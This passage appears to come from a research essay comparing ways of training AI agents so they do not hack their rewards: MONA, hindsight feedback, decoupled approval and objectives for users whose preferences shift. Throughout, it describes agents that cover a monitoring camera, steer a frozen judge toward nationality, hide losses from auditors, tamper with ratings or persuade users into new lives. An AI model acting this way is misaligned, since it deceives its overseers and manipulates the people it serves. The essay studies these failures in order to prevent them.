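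If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator instead, it has much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues consider an imperfect simulator better than nothing, because the agent has no incentive to use real-world features that the simulator lacks. For example, it can't learn to exploit a bug in the factory's accounting software if the simulated software doesn't have the bug. It can still learn to exploit the simulator's own errors, and a developer might as well run ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

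In the most extreme case, the agent plays out the whole task in the real environment, and the overseer computes her approval from the final reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA then has no benefit.

The earlier Camera Dropbox figures show how the sources differ, if a single push now covers the camera. That push is worth 0.92 if one block then goes into the hole and 1.85 if both do. The honest move earns 0.95 in every case below, so the agent learns to cover the camera wherever the push earns more than that.

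| Source of the approval | What covering the camera earns |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how she would finish the task | 0.92 |
| Overseer predicts the agent's progress and sees no point in the push | 0.92 |
| Market whose traders know about the camera | 1.85 |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator | 0.92 if she stops after one block, 1.85 if she carries on because the episode hasn't ended |
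| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | 1.85, or 0.92 if nothing can block the simulated camera |
| Agent finishes the task in the real environment | 1.85 |

The market does worse here than an overseer who finishes the task and stops after one block, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Farquhar and colleagues leave comparing the six in a realistic setting to future work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tested learned overseers but none that finished the task in a simulator, so it leaves open whether safety falls steadily as outcome dependence grows.

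### When a frozen model finishes the loan task

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on the outcome of finishing the task, with a language model as the overseer. In the loan task, the agent wrote a summary, and a model with fixed weights used it to make the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, so the agent's own later rewards could not reinforce the summary.

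The unwanted behaviour came back anyway. The agent quickly learned to write summaries that did not openly mention nationality but led the frozen model to take it into account. Changing only the applicant's nationality changed the score. The MONA agent had not done this when its approval came from a model that judged the summary itself.

MONA's theorem assumes that later events don't affect the approval for a step. Here the frozen model's decision came after the summary and determined the summary's approval, so the agent had an incentive to control that decision. Using a frozen model removes any incentive for the agent to coordinate with its future self, but the agent can still learn how the frozen model reacts.

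The approval in the main Camera Dropbox experiments was also the expected future reward of another agent, yet hacking did not return there. That other agent always pushed in one block, so nothing the trained agent did could turn the rest of the task into a hack. The frozen loan model, by contrast, read the agent's summary and could be influenced by it. A person who takes over an AI's half-finished work is probably more like the loan model, because she has to rely on the AI's notes.

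Another analysis in the paper makes the distinction between single-step and multi-step hacking less clear. The researchers gave summaries written by the ordinarily trained agent to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the agent's success came mostly from its summaries and depended little on its making the decision itself. Later, the agent decided better than the frozen model, which suggests that it had learned to read hints in its own summaries. Farquhar and colleagues call the early strategy a single-step hack. By that standard, the agent in the frozen-model experiment was also committing a single-step hack, although they present that result as the return of multi-step hacking. A developer who classifies hacks by counting steps may therefore misjudge which ones a method will stop. Asking which later events affect the reward is safer.

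### What the MONA and RLHS papers disagree about

In discussing RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues class sycophancy as single-step hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent. They would still rather keep foresight approval and deal with such hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools and assistants. They think this will be safer for future superhuman models, and they cite the frozen-model experiment as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback.

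Liang and colleagues think the problem is the rater's forecast, because the AI has just influenced the beliefs behind it. They say this applies to a separate evaluator as well as the user, since the evaluator's beliefs also depend on the conversation. On this view, the AI can corrupt even a more careful judge's forecast, and hindsight helps because the judge no longer has to predict the outcome.

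The frozen-model experiment is weaker evidence against RLHS than Farquhar and colleagues suggest. The final score in the loan task came from records in which nationality always predicted the right answer. The experiment therefore tested an automatic outcome score instead of hindsight endorsement, since nobody considered how the agent had reached its result before deciding whether to endorse it. In the RLHS shop, by contrast, a customer who learned that a television lacked the feature she needed had good reason to be unhappy.

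The experiment is still relevant because RLHS resembles the version in which the overseer finishes the task in a simulator. The chatbot has a similar incentive to nudge the customer towards whatever the simulator makes look better than it is, or whatever she later rates too highly.

The RLHS results are also weaker evidence against foresight approval than they seem. The customer who rated the chatbot at the end of the chat couldn't see the product specifications, but the simulated outcome depended on them. An overseer with the product list could have caught a false claim about 3D films without seeing any outcome. An evaluator's beliefs do depend on the conversation, as Liang and colleagues argue, but much less if she has another source of facts.

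Researchers could separate the effect of hindsight from that of better information by training another chatbot on ratings from someone who sees the specifications but no outcome. If that chatbot advised customers as well as the RLHS chatbot did, hindsight would add little in this kind of shop. Hindsight should add more where the facts available beforehand aren't enough to predict the outcome, as with a laptop that breaks after a year.

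The two approaches are compatible for short advice. If a developer treats a whole conversation as one step, the chatbot has no later step to prepare for, so MONA's limit on credit does little harm and single-step deception is the main danger. The developer could rate each conversation after simulating its outcome and pass no reward from one conversation to another. Training would then not reward the chatbot for controlling real events after the chat, though it would still reward the chatbot for influencing the simulated ones.

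Rating actions by their simulated outcomes conflicts with MONA when an agent takes many actions whose effects build up. Suppose the factory's owner rates each of her purchasing agent's actions after seeing a simulation of the rest of the year. If the simulation includes the accounting software, a hidden account that the agent opens in January may raise the profit she sees for December, so she gives that action a good rating. Under MONA, she would rate the new account in January without a simulation and would probably see no use for it. But she would also approve the cheap supplier, whose faulty parts a good simulation might have revealed.

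Each paper mostly tested its method on tasks that favor it. The RLHS experiments covered short conversations about shops, restaurants and courses, while the MONA experiments used tasks in which an early step could spoil the evaluation of a later one. The results don't show which method would do better on a year of purchasing.

### Correcting the overseer with outcomes

A developer could use outcomes without rewarding the agent for them. The overseer would rate each action in advance, based on the results she forecasts, and the agent would learn only from those ratings. Auditors would later compare her forecasts with the actual results and help her forecast better, but their audit of an action would not change the agent's reward for it. They could spend far more time on each case than she can, because they need to check only a sample.

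However, outcomes can leak back into the agent's reward through the overseer. Suppose she corrects her rating of each kind of action by moving it a quarter of the way towards the average verdict on past results:

$$F_{n+1}(a) = \tfrac{3}{4}\,F_n(a) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,H(a)$$

Here $F_n$ is her foresight rating after $n$ corrections and $H$ is the hindsight verdict. The table applies this to the factory's four actions, using the same invented ratings as before and assuming the owner has results for all four.

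| Action | First rating | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain and sound | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B: attractive, with a hidden harm | 8 | 5 | 2.75 |
| C: odd-looking but excellent | 3 | 4.75 | 6.06 |
| D: makes a loss look like a gain | 2 | 4.5 | 6.38 |

The agent starts by choosing the cheap supplier. After one correction it chooses the sound contract, so the audit has worked. After two corrections it chooses to hide losses in an account the owner never checks. No action earned a reward from its own outcome, but the owner learned from outcomes that this kind of action seems to make money. If the auditors had found the hidden account, they would have given D a verdict of −10. D's rating would then have fallen to −3.25 after two corrections, and the agent would have chosen C, the best action.

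Myopic optimization doesn't prevent this leak. The agent has no incentive to deceive today's auditors to get a better rating later, but the next round of training still favours the kinds of action that happened to deceive them. The leak is smaller if auditors correct the owner's beliefs about the world instead of her ratings. If they tell her that a supplier's parts fail after a year, she can lower her rating of that contract without learning to like whatever happened to come before a large reported profit. The auditors must still get their facts from sources the agent can't influence.

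The learned overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* is a small example of this design. Its training examples already identified the hacks, so a successful deception couldn't be counted as a good result.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Another design prevents an action from corrupting the overseer's rating of it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked how to train an agent that can tamper with every form of feedback it receives.

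The simplest protection is for the agent to describe a proposed action and wait for a person to rate it before acting, so that the action can't corrupt the rating. But the agent would have to wait for a reply at every step, which the paper calls impractical.

Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its current policy. It takes one and asks the overseer to rate the other. The rating reinforces only the action the agent asked about, and, as in MONA, no action gets credit from another action's rating.

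Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 5 to the next rating. Under standard training, pressing the button earns 5 and honest work earns 1, so the agent learns to press it. If the agent instead uses decoupled approval and presses the button with probability $p$, ratings of honest work average $1 + 5p$ and ratings of pressing the button average $5p$. Honest work rates 1 higher for any $p$, so training favours it even though the overseer doesn't know about the button.

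The paper proves that, under this kind of tampering, the average training update is the same as it would be without tampering. In experiments in a simulated 3D world built for studying tampering, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still did their task well. However, one version of the algorithm can learn to tamper unless it corrects for how often the agent asks about each action.

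The proof also assumes that tampering changes the rating by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Misleading claims raise some ratings more than others. Suppose honest work is rated 1 and promoting a bad supplier is rated 0, but the agent promotes the supplier with a false report that adds 5 to the rating of promotion and nothing to the rating of honest work. If the agent promotes the supplier with probability $p$, promotion gets an average rating of $5p$, so training reinforces it once $p$ exceeds one in five. No method works if an agent's action replaces every rating with the same number, because the agent can then learn nothing from the ratings.

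Uesato and colleagues assume that the user knows the environment well enough to rate an action accurately for its long-term effects. Liang and colleagues doubt this. Decoupled approval protects an honest rating from being corrupted on its way to the agent, but it doesn't correct an honest rating that is mistaken, which RLHS is designed to do. A developer could combine the two by showing the user a simulated result of the action the agent asked about, since the agent hasn't actually taken that action.

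Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar to their own approach but based on stronger assumptions. They also relate it to approval from a frozen model, because both try to remove a link between the agent and its rating. In the frozen-model experiment, however, the approval depended on what happened after the summary the agent had written, so the agent could still influence its rating.

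### Predicting which action people will endorse

A more speculative design uses no reward. A developer would train a model to answer questions by supervised learning, which adjusts the model until its answers match known examples. An agent would then ask the model which action people will consider best in hindsight, and take that action. The examples could include questions that nobody could answer at the time, such as what the temperature would be four months later, so the model could learn more than its teachers knew.

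This training is appealing because it only changes the model's answers to fit the facts, whereas reinforcement learning can reward an answer for changing the facts. The model is therefore less likely to learn to manipulate people on purpose, but a very capable model could still have goals of its own.

The design can also fail with a model that has no goals, because the developer has asked for the wrong thing. In the original table of four actions, the factory's owner gives the disguised loss 12 in hindsight and the excellent delivery schedule 10, so a model that accurately predicts her verdict recommends the disguised loss. The prediction may also make itself true, since she may later call whichever of the two the model recommends the best choice. Either prediction would then be correct, so the developer couldn't use accuracy to choose between them.

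The developer could add examples in which the honest action is the right answer to such questions, and have a panel of earlier versions of the model check each one. Suppose an example needs approval from all four versions on the panel, and each version wrongly approves 10% of bad examples. If their mistakes are independent, one bad example in 10,000 gets through. If they tend to make the same mistakes because they all learned from the same reports, nearly 10% may get through. Adding a human reviewer helps only if she knows something the reports leave out.

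The developer could instead ask which action has the highest expected value, given everything the model could work out in the time available. A successful deception would no longer count as a good answer. But the model would be making a foresight judgement for the owner, who could check its forecasts only by comparing them with results.

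## When the action changes the person who judges it

When the cheap supplier's parts fail, the factory owner learns something she would have wanted to know before she signed, and her judgment changes only because she has more information. Alice's case is harder, because she may have known all the facts about her diet both before and after her AI assistant soothed away her worries about fast food. Her judgment changed because she now wants something different, not because the assistant hid evidence or she misremembers the odds.

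Her change of mind can be split into two parts. Let $R_0$ be her standards before the action and $R_T$ her standards afterwards, with $F$, $H_T$ and $o_T$ as before:

$$H_T - F = \big[R_0(s,a,o_T) - F(s,a)\big] + \big[R_T(s,a,o_T) - R_0(s,a,o_T)\big]$$

The change in Alice's rating combines what she learned from the result with how far her standards moved. Suppose she expected a year of fast food to be worth −5. By her old standards the year turns out to be worth −6, but she now rates it 7. Her rating has risen by 12 points, with learning contributing −1 and her changed standards contributing 13. A developer who trains on hindsight endorsement sees only the 12-point rise, so training rewards the assistant for changing Alice just as it would for serving her well.

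### Expecting to be glad

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad later. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. She expects to be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. She thinks this is good reasoning because she will be glad for the same reason she ought to work, which is that things will go better if she does.

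The same reasoning fails for a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a child. If she has the child, she will love him and be glad she didn't wait. The philosopher Derek Parfit remarked in 1984 that a teenage mother can reasonably have no regrets, even though things would have been better if she had waited. Harman agrees that the mother's gladness is reasonable and involves no mistake about the facts, but she denies that the girl can use it as a reason to conceive now.

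She argues against a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse at judging by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a better-informed future self is a kind of expert. But preferences can reasonably depend on whom we love, and that changes. The mother loves an actual child, but when she was a girl making the choice, she didn't yet love anyone whose existence depended on it.

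The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love a child born in her twenties. Predicted gladness therefore supports both choices. Harman also denies that this makes both reasonable, because the girl can already see that her life will go much better if she waits. Comparing degrees of gladness doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will be passionately glad, and if she doesn't, she will feel only the mild satisfaction of having been prudent.

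Expecting to be glad about a choice is evidence for making it, but other facts can undermine that evidence. Harman's examples include gladness that would be unreasonable, that would rest on misleading evidence, that would come from attachment to someone, or that would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. An AI that changes someone's life can easily cause the last two.

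Harman's argument depends on a judgement about which choice is better, made independently of the later preference. Few people would dispute that judgement in the girl's case. Harman also argues that parents should cure a deaf baby even though they would later be glad they hadn't, and she acknowledges that this is controversial. She has shown that later praise can't settle disagreements about which life is better, so they still have to be settled some other way.

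### The best case for the later judge

If the earlier judge always decided, nobody could educate a child who didn't want to learn. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin argues that parents may restrict a child's freedom because children lack some of the abilities needed for rational decisions. He describes this as a wager that the child will later recognise the restrictions as wise, and calls the idea "future-oriented consent". The philosopher Eric Chwang credits Dworkin with first suggesting that consent given afterwards might count, and notes that Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977.

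A man who refused treatment while addicted may be grateful, once sober, that his family pushed him into it. Craving distorted his earlier judgment, so his later one deserves more trust. Parfit thought that reasons a person will have in the future can have authority over her now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Yonatan Shemmer thinks this is partly right, since future reasons sometimes have that authority.

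In both examples, though, we have a reason to trust the later judge besides the approval itself. Schooling gives a child abilities that are useful for almost any life she might choose, and Dworkin thinks any rational person would want goods of that kind. The addict regains a capacity for judgement that he had lost. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* treats later approval as a sign that interference was justified, not as what justifies it. In its example, someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge. People whose judgement was impaired usually welcome the interference later, but stopping this person was right even if he condemns it.

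A person can also give up in advance her authority to change her instructions later. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. Dworkin thinks the men may refuse to release him, since his new wish is what he wanted to guard against. Alice's first instruction, to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, was similar. On Dworkin's view, her assistant should have refused to order the fast food, and it certainly shouldn't have tried to influence her worries.

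Such instructions have limits. In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Angela Sun (2025) doubts that either prior or subsequent consent can keep consent valid after a person tries to withdraw it. Discussing the use of people's bodies, she argues that people have no authority to deny their future selves the ability to protect their bodily integrity. An assistant that declines to place an order restricts Alice far less, because she can still buy the food herself.

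### Nudges that produce their own approval

Economists and lawyers have faced the same problem in public policy. A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others, for instance by making it the default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein admits in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) that this test is ambiguous.

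Sunstein's test asks whether a nudge makes people better off by their own judgment. It works well for someone who already knows what she wants, such as a traveller whom clearer signs help to reach her gate, or a smoker who wants to stop and needs help with self-control. It fails when people would be content with whichever option they were nudged towards, or when the nudge itself creates the preference they later report. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Jason Collins quotes a passage that includes people who didn't want the nudge beforehand but are grateful for it afterwards. Sunstein accepts that they meet the test if one asks them afterwards, but he doesn't think this shows that the designer served their earlier wishes.

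The philosopher L. A. Paul studies larger changes, which she calls personally transformative experiences because they change a person's values. Richard Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) describes Paul and Sunstein's worry that a person nudged into such an experience will approve of the nudge only because her values have changed. Judging beforehand is also difficult, because people often can't fully imagine what such a change will be like. A woman who rejects a new life in advance may know every fact about it that anyone could tell her and still not know what living it would be like.

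### An AI that persuades someone into a new life

Suppose that Ruth, a lawyer, asks an AI to help organise her week. Over several months it persuades her to leave the law and join a farming commune. The AI never lies to her, and she knows in advance what the work, the income and the company will be like. At the start she would have rejected the move. A year later she praises both the move and the AI.

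An overseer who relies on hindsight endorsement alone would give the AI a high rating. Harman would ask why Ruth praises the move. If she praises it because her health and friendships are better, in ways she cared about when she was a lawyer, her praise is good evidence that the AI chose well. If she praises it because she now loves the people there and can't imagine being a lawyer, her praise would be reasonable but wouldn't show that the AI chose well, because she might have been just as glad if she had stayed.

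Dworkin's argument about children does little to justify what the AI did, because Ruth is a competent adult and never asked it to change her mind. The AI would have a better defence if she had first said she kept losing her nerve about leaving the law and wanted to be pushed. Sunstein's test gives no single answer if she would have been content with either life. Paul's work suggests that Ruth's original objection wasn't fully informed either, which is a reason for a trial month at the commune before she resigns. A trial could change her too, but she could still go back.

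A more persuasive AI also gets more praise, but an overseer learns less from each instance of it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the move was good for Ruth. If people praise good moves 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time, her praise raises that chance to 75%. If the AI is so persuasive that people also praise bad moves 90% of the time, the chance stays at 50%.

Education and recovery have less of this problem. A good teacher gives her students skills they can use to reject what she taught them. If Ruth's AI had taught her to compare ways of living, and some of the people it taught had decided to stay in the law, her decision to leave would be better evidence that leaving suited her.

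### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user has a different reward function in each state of mind. In one of their examples, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer. If the AI does nothing, he goes back to his original views. The original Bob rates each exposure −100 and the believer rates it 100.

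Suppose the AI acts for five days, and doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob both before and after he becomes a believer. The first day's exposure makes him a believer, but he still rates that day's exposure by his original standards. The table compares exposing him every day with doing nothing.

| Objective | Whose standards count | Score for daily exposure | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's on each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Exposes him |
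| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 500 | Exposes him |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | −500 | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the AI | −500 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's on each day, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Not allowed | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob's today, ignoring later days | −100 on the first day | Nothing |
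| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | −500 or 500 | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | −500 for the original Bob, so he vetoes it | Nothing |

Real-time reward can favor exposure, even though it may seem the fairest method because it scores each day by the preferences Bob has that day. Over $N$ days exposure scores $100(N-2)$, so it beats doing nothing from the third day on. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone, an AI that plans far enough ahead will change the person if the changed person's long-run average reward would be higher than the best the original person could get.

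Final reward ignores the original Bob altogether, so it gives the AI an incentive to change him even if the AI acts only once. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles this objective, because people rate a response after it has had its effect on them.

Serving the initial preferences removes the incentive for the original Bob. But if Bob is already a believer when training starts, the same objective gives the AI a reason to keep him one, and to bring him back if he changes his mind. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's first preferences might similarly encourage unhealthy thoughts that the client would have come to question. Initial preferences can even give an AI a reason to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which a man, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps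 him there, although he then rates each period −10.

Natural shifts reward lets Bob's standards develop as they would have without the AI, which avoids some of this lock-in. But the AI can't help him improve on that development, and it may still push Derek into poetry. The constrained version rules out all influence, which in most of the paper's examples means the AI can do nothing. A privileged reward function works if the designer picks the right one, but she then has to make the judgement that the other objectives were meant to avoid.

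An AI that maximizes only immediate reward doesn't try to change the original Bob, because the first exposure would lower that day's reward. Clickbait pleases users immediately but makes them distrust later recommendations, so only an AI that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

MONA's far-sighted approval could help with clickbait, since an overseer who expected users to lose trust would rate it lower. But she also has to decide whether to judge by Bob's present standards or his future ones. If she predicts how satisfied he will be on each of the five days, the first exposure scores −100 now and 400 later, so she approves of it in advance. If she judges the same forecast by his present standards, she rejects it, so foresight approval protects the original Bob only if she uses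 those standards.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the AI follow only policies that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Teaching Bob to check sources would pass if the original Bob rated it 2 and the believer rated it 5. However, this rule is very strict. If one version loses 1 point and another gains 1,000, the AI must do nothing.

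ParetoUD's caution seems wise in the conspiracy theory story, but with the same numbers it would also forbid an exercise class that Bob dreads on the first day and loves from the second. Real-time reward would recommend the influence in both cases. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a different story with identical numbers can make the influence in their own example seem desirable. The scores measure how much Bob's earlier and later selves like the result, but not how the AI changed him or whether he can now judge better.

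Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function and can say what "doing nothing" means. Their model can't directly represent a person's wish about being changed, such as Ruth's request for a push. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

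### What developers ask their models to respect

AI companies already have to choose between these judges when they write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that ranks instructions by authority and aims to give users as much freedom as safety allows. That favours the user giving the instructions. But ranking by authority doesn't settle which of Alice's two requests to follow, because both came from the same user.

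Other parts of OpenAI's guidance have restricted the AI's influence on people instead of choosing who judges its actions. The first Model Spec, from 2024, had a default that Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists as "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, it has the same drawback as the constrained objective, because a tutor sometimes has to change a pupil's mind. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a narrower aim for a later version, answering sensitive questions thoughtfully "without promoting any particular agenda".

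*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for working code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but her reliance would no longer meet this condition if she had said she wanted to improve. The judge here is a hypothetical, reflective version of the user, and so is closer to a privileged reward function than to the actual user before or after the action.

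For deception, Anthropic asks whether people would consent to a false belief if they understood what was happening. This test relies on the judgment a fully informed person would make beforehand, so a user's later gratitude wouldn't excuse the deception. Anthropic judges manipulation by the means used, and the term covers influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. But Anthropic also wants people to leave their conversations feeling better off, which they can report only afterward.

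Ruth's AI told no lies, so the rule on deception wouldn't apply. The rule on manipulation would apply if the AI had exploited her fears or loneliness. Even if it had used only honest arguments, months of unrequested persuasion would conflict with Anthropic's wish that Claude be wary of promoting its own views. The standard of endorsement on reflection is harder to apply, because Ruth would reject the move if she reflected on it before leaving the law but endorse it if she did so a year later.
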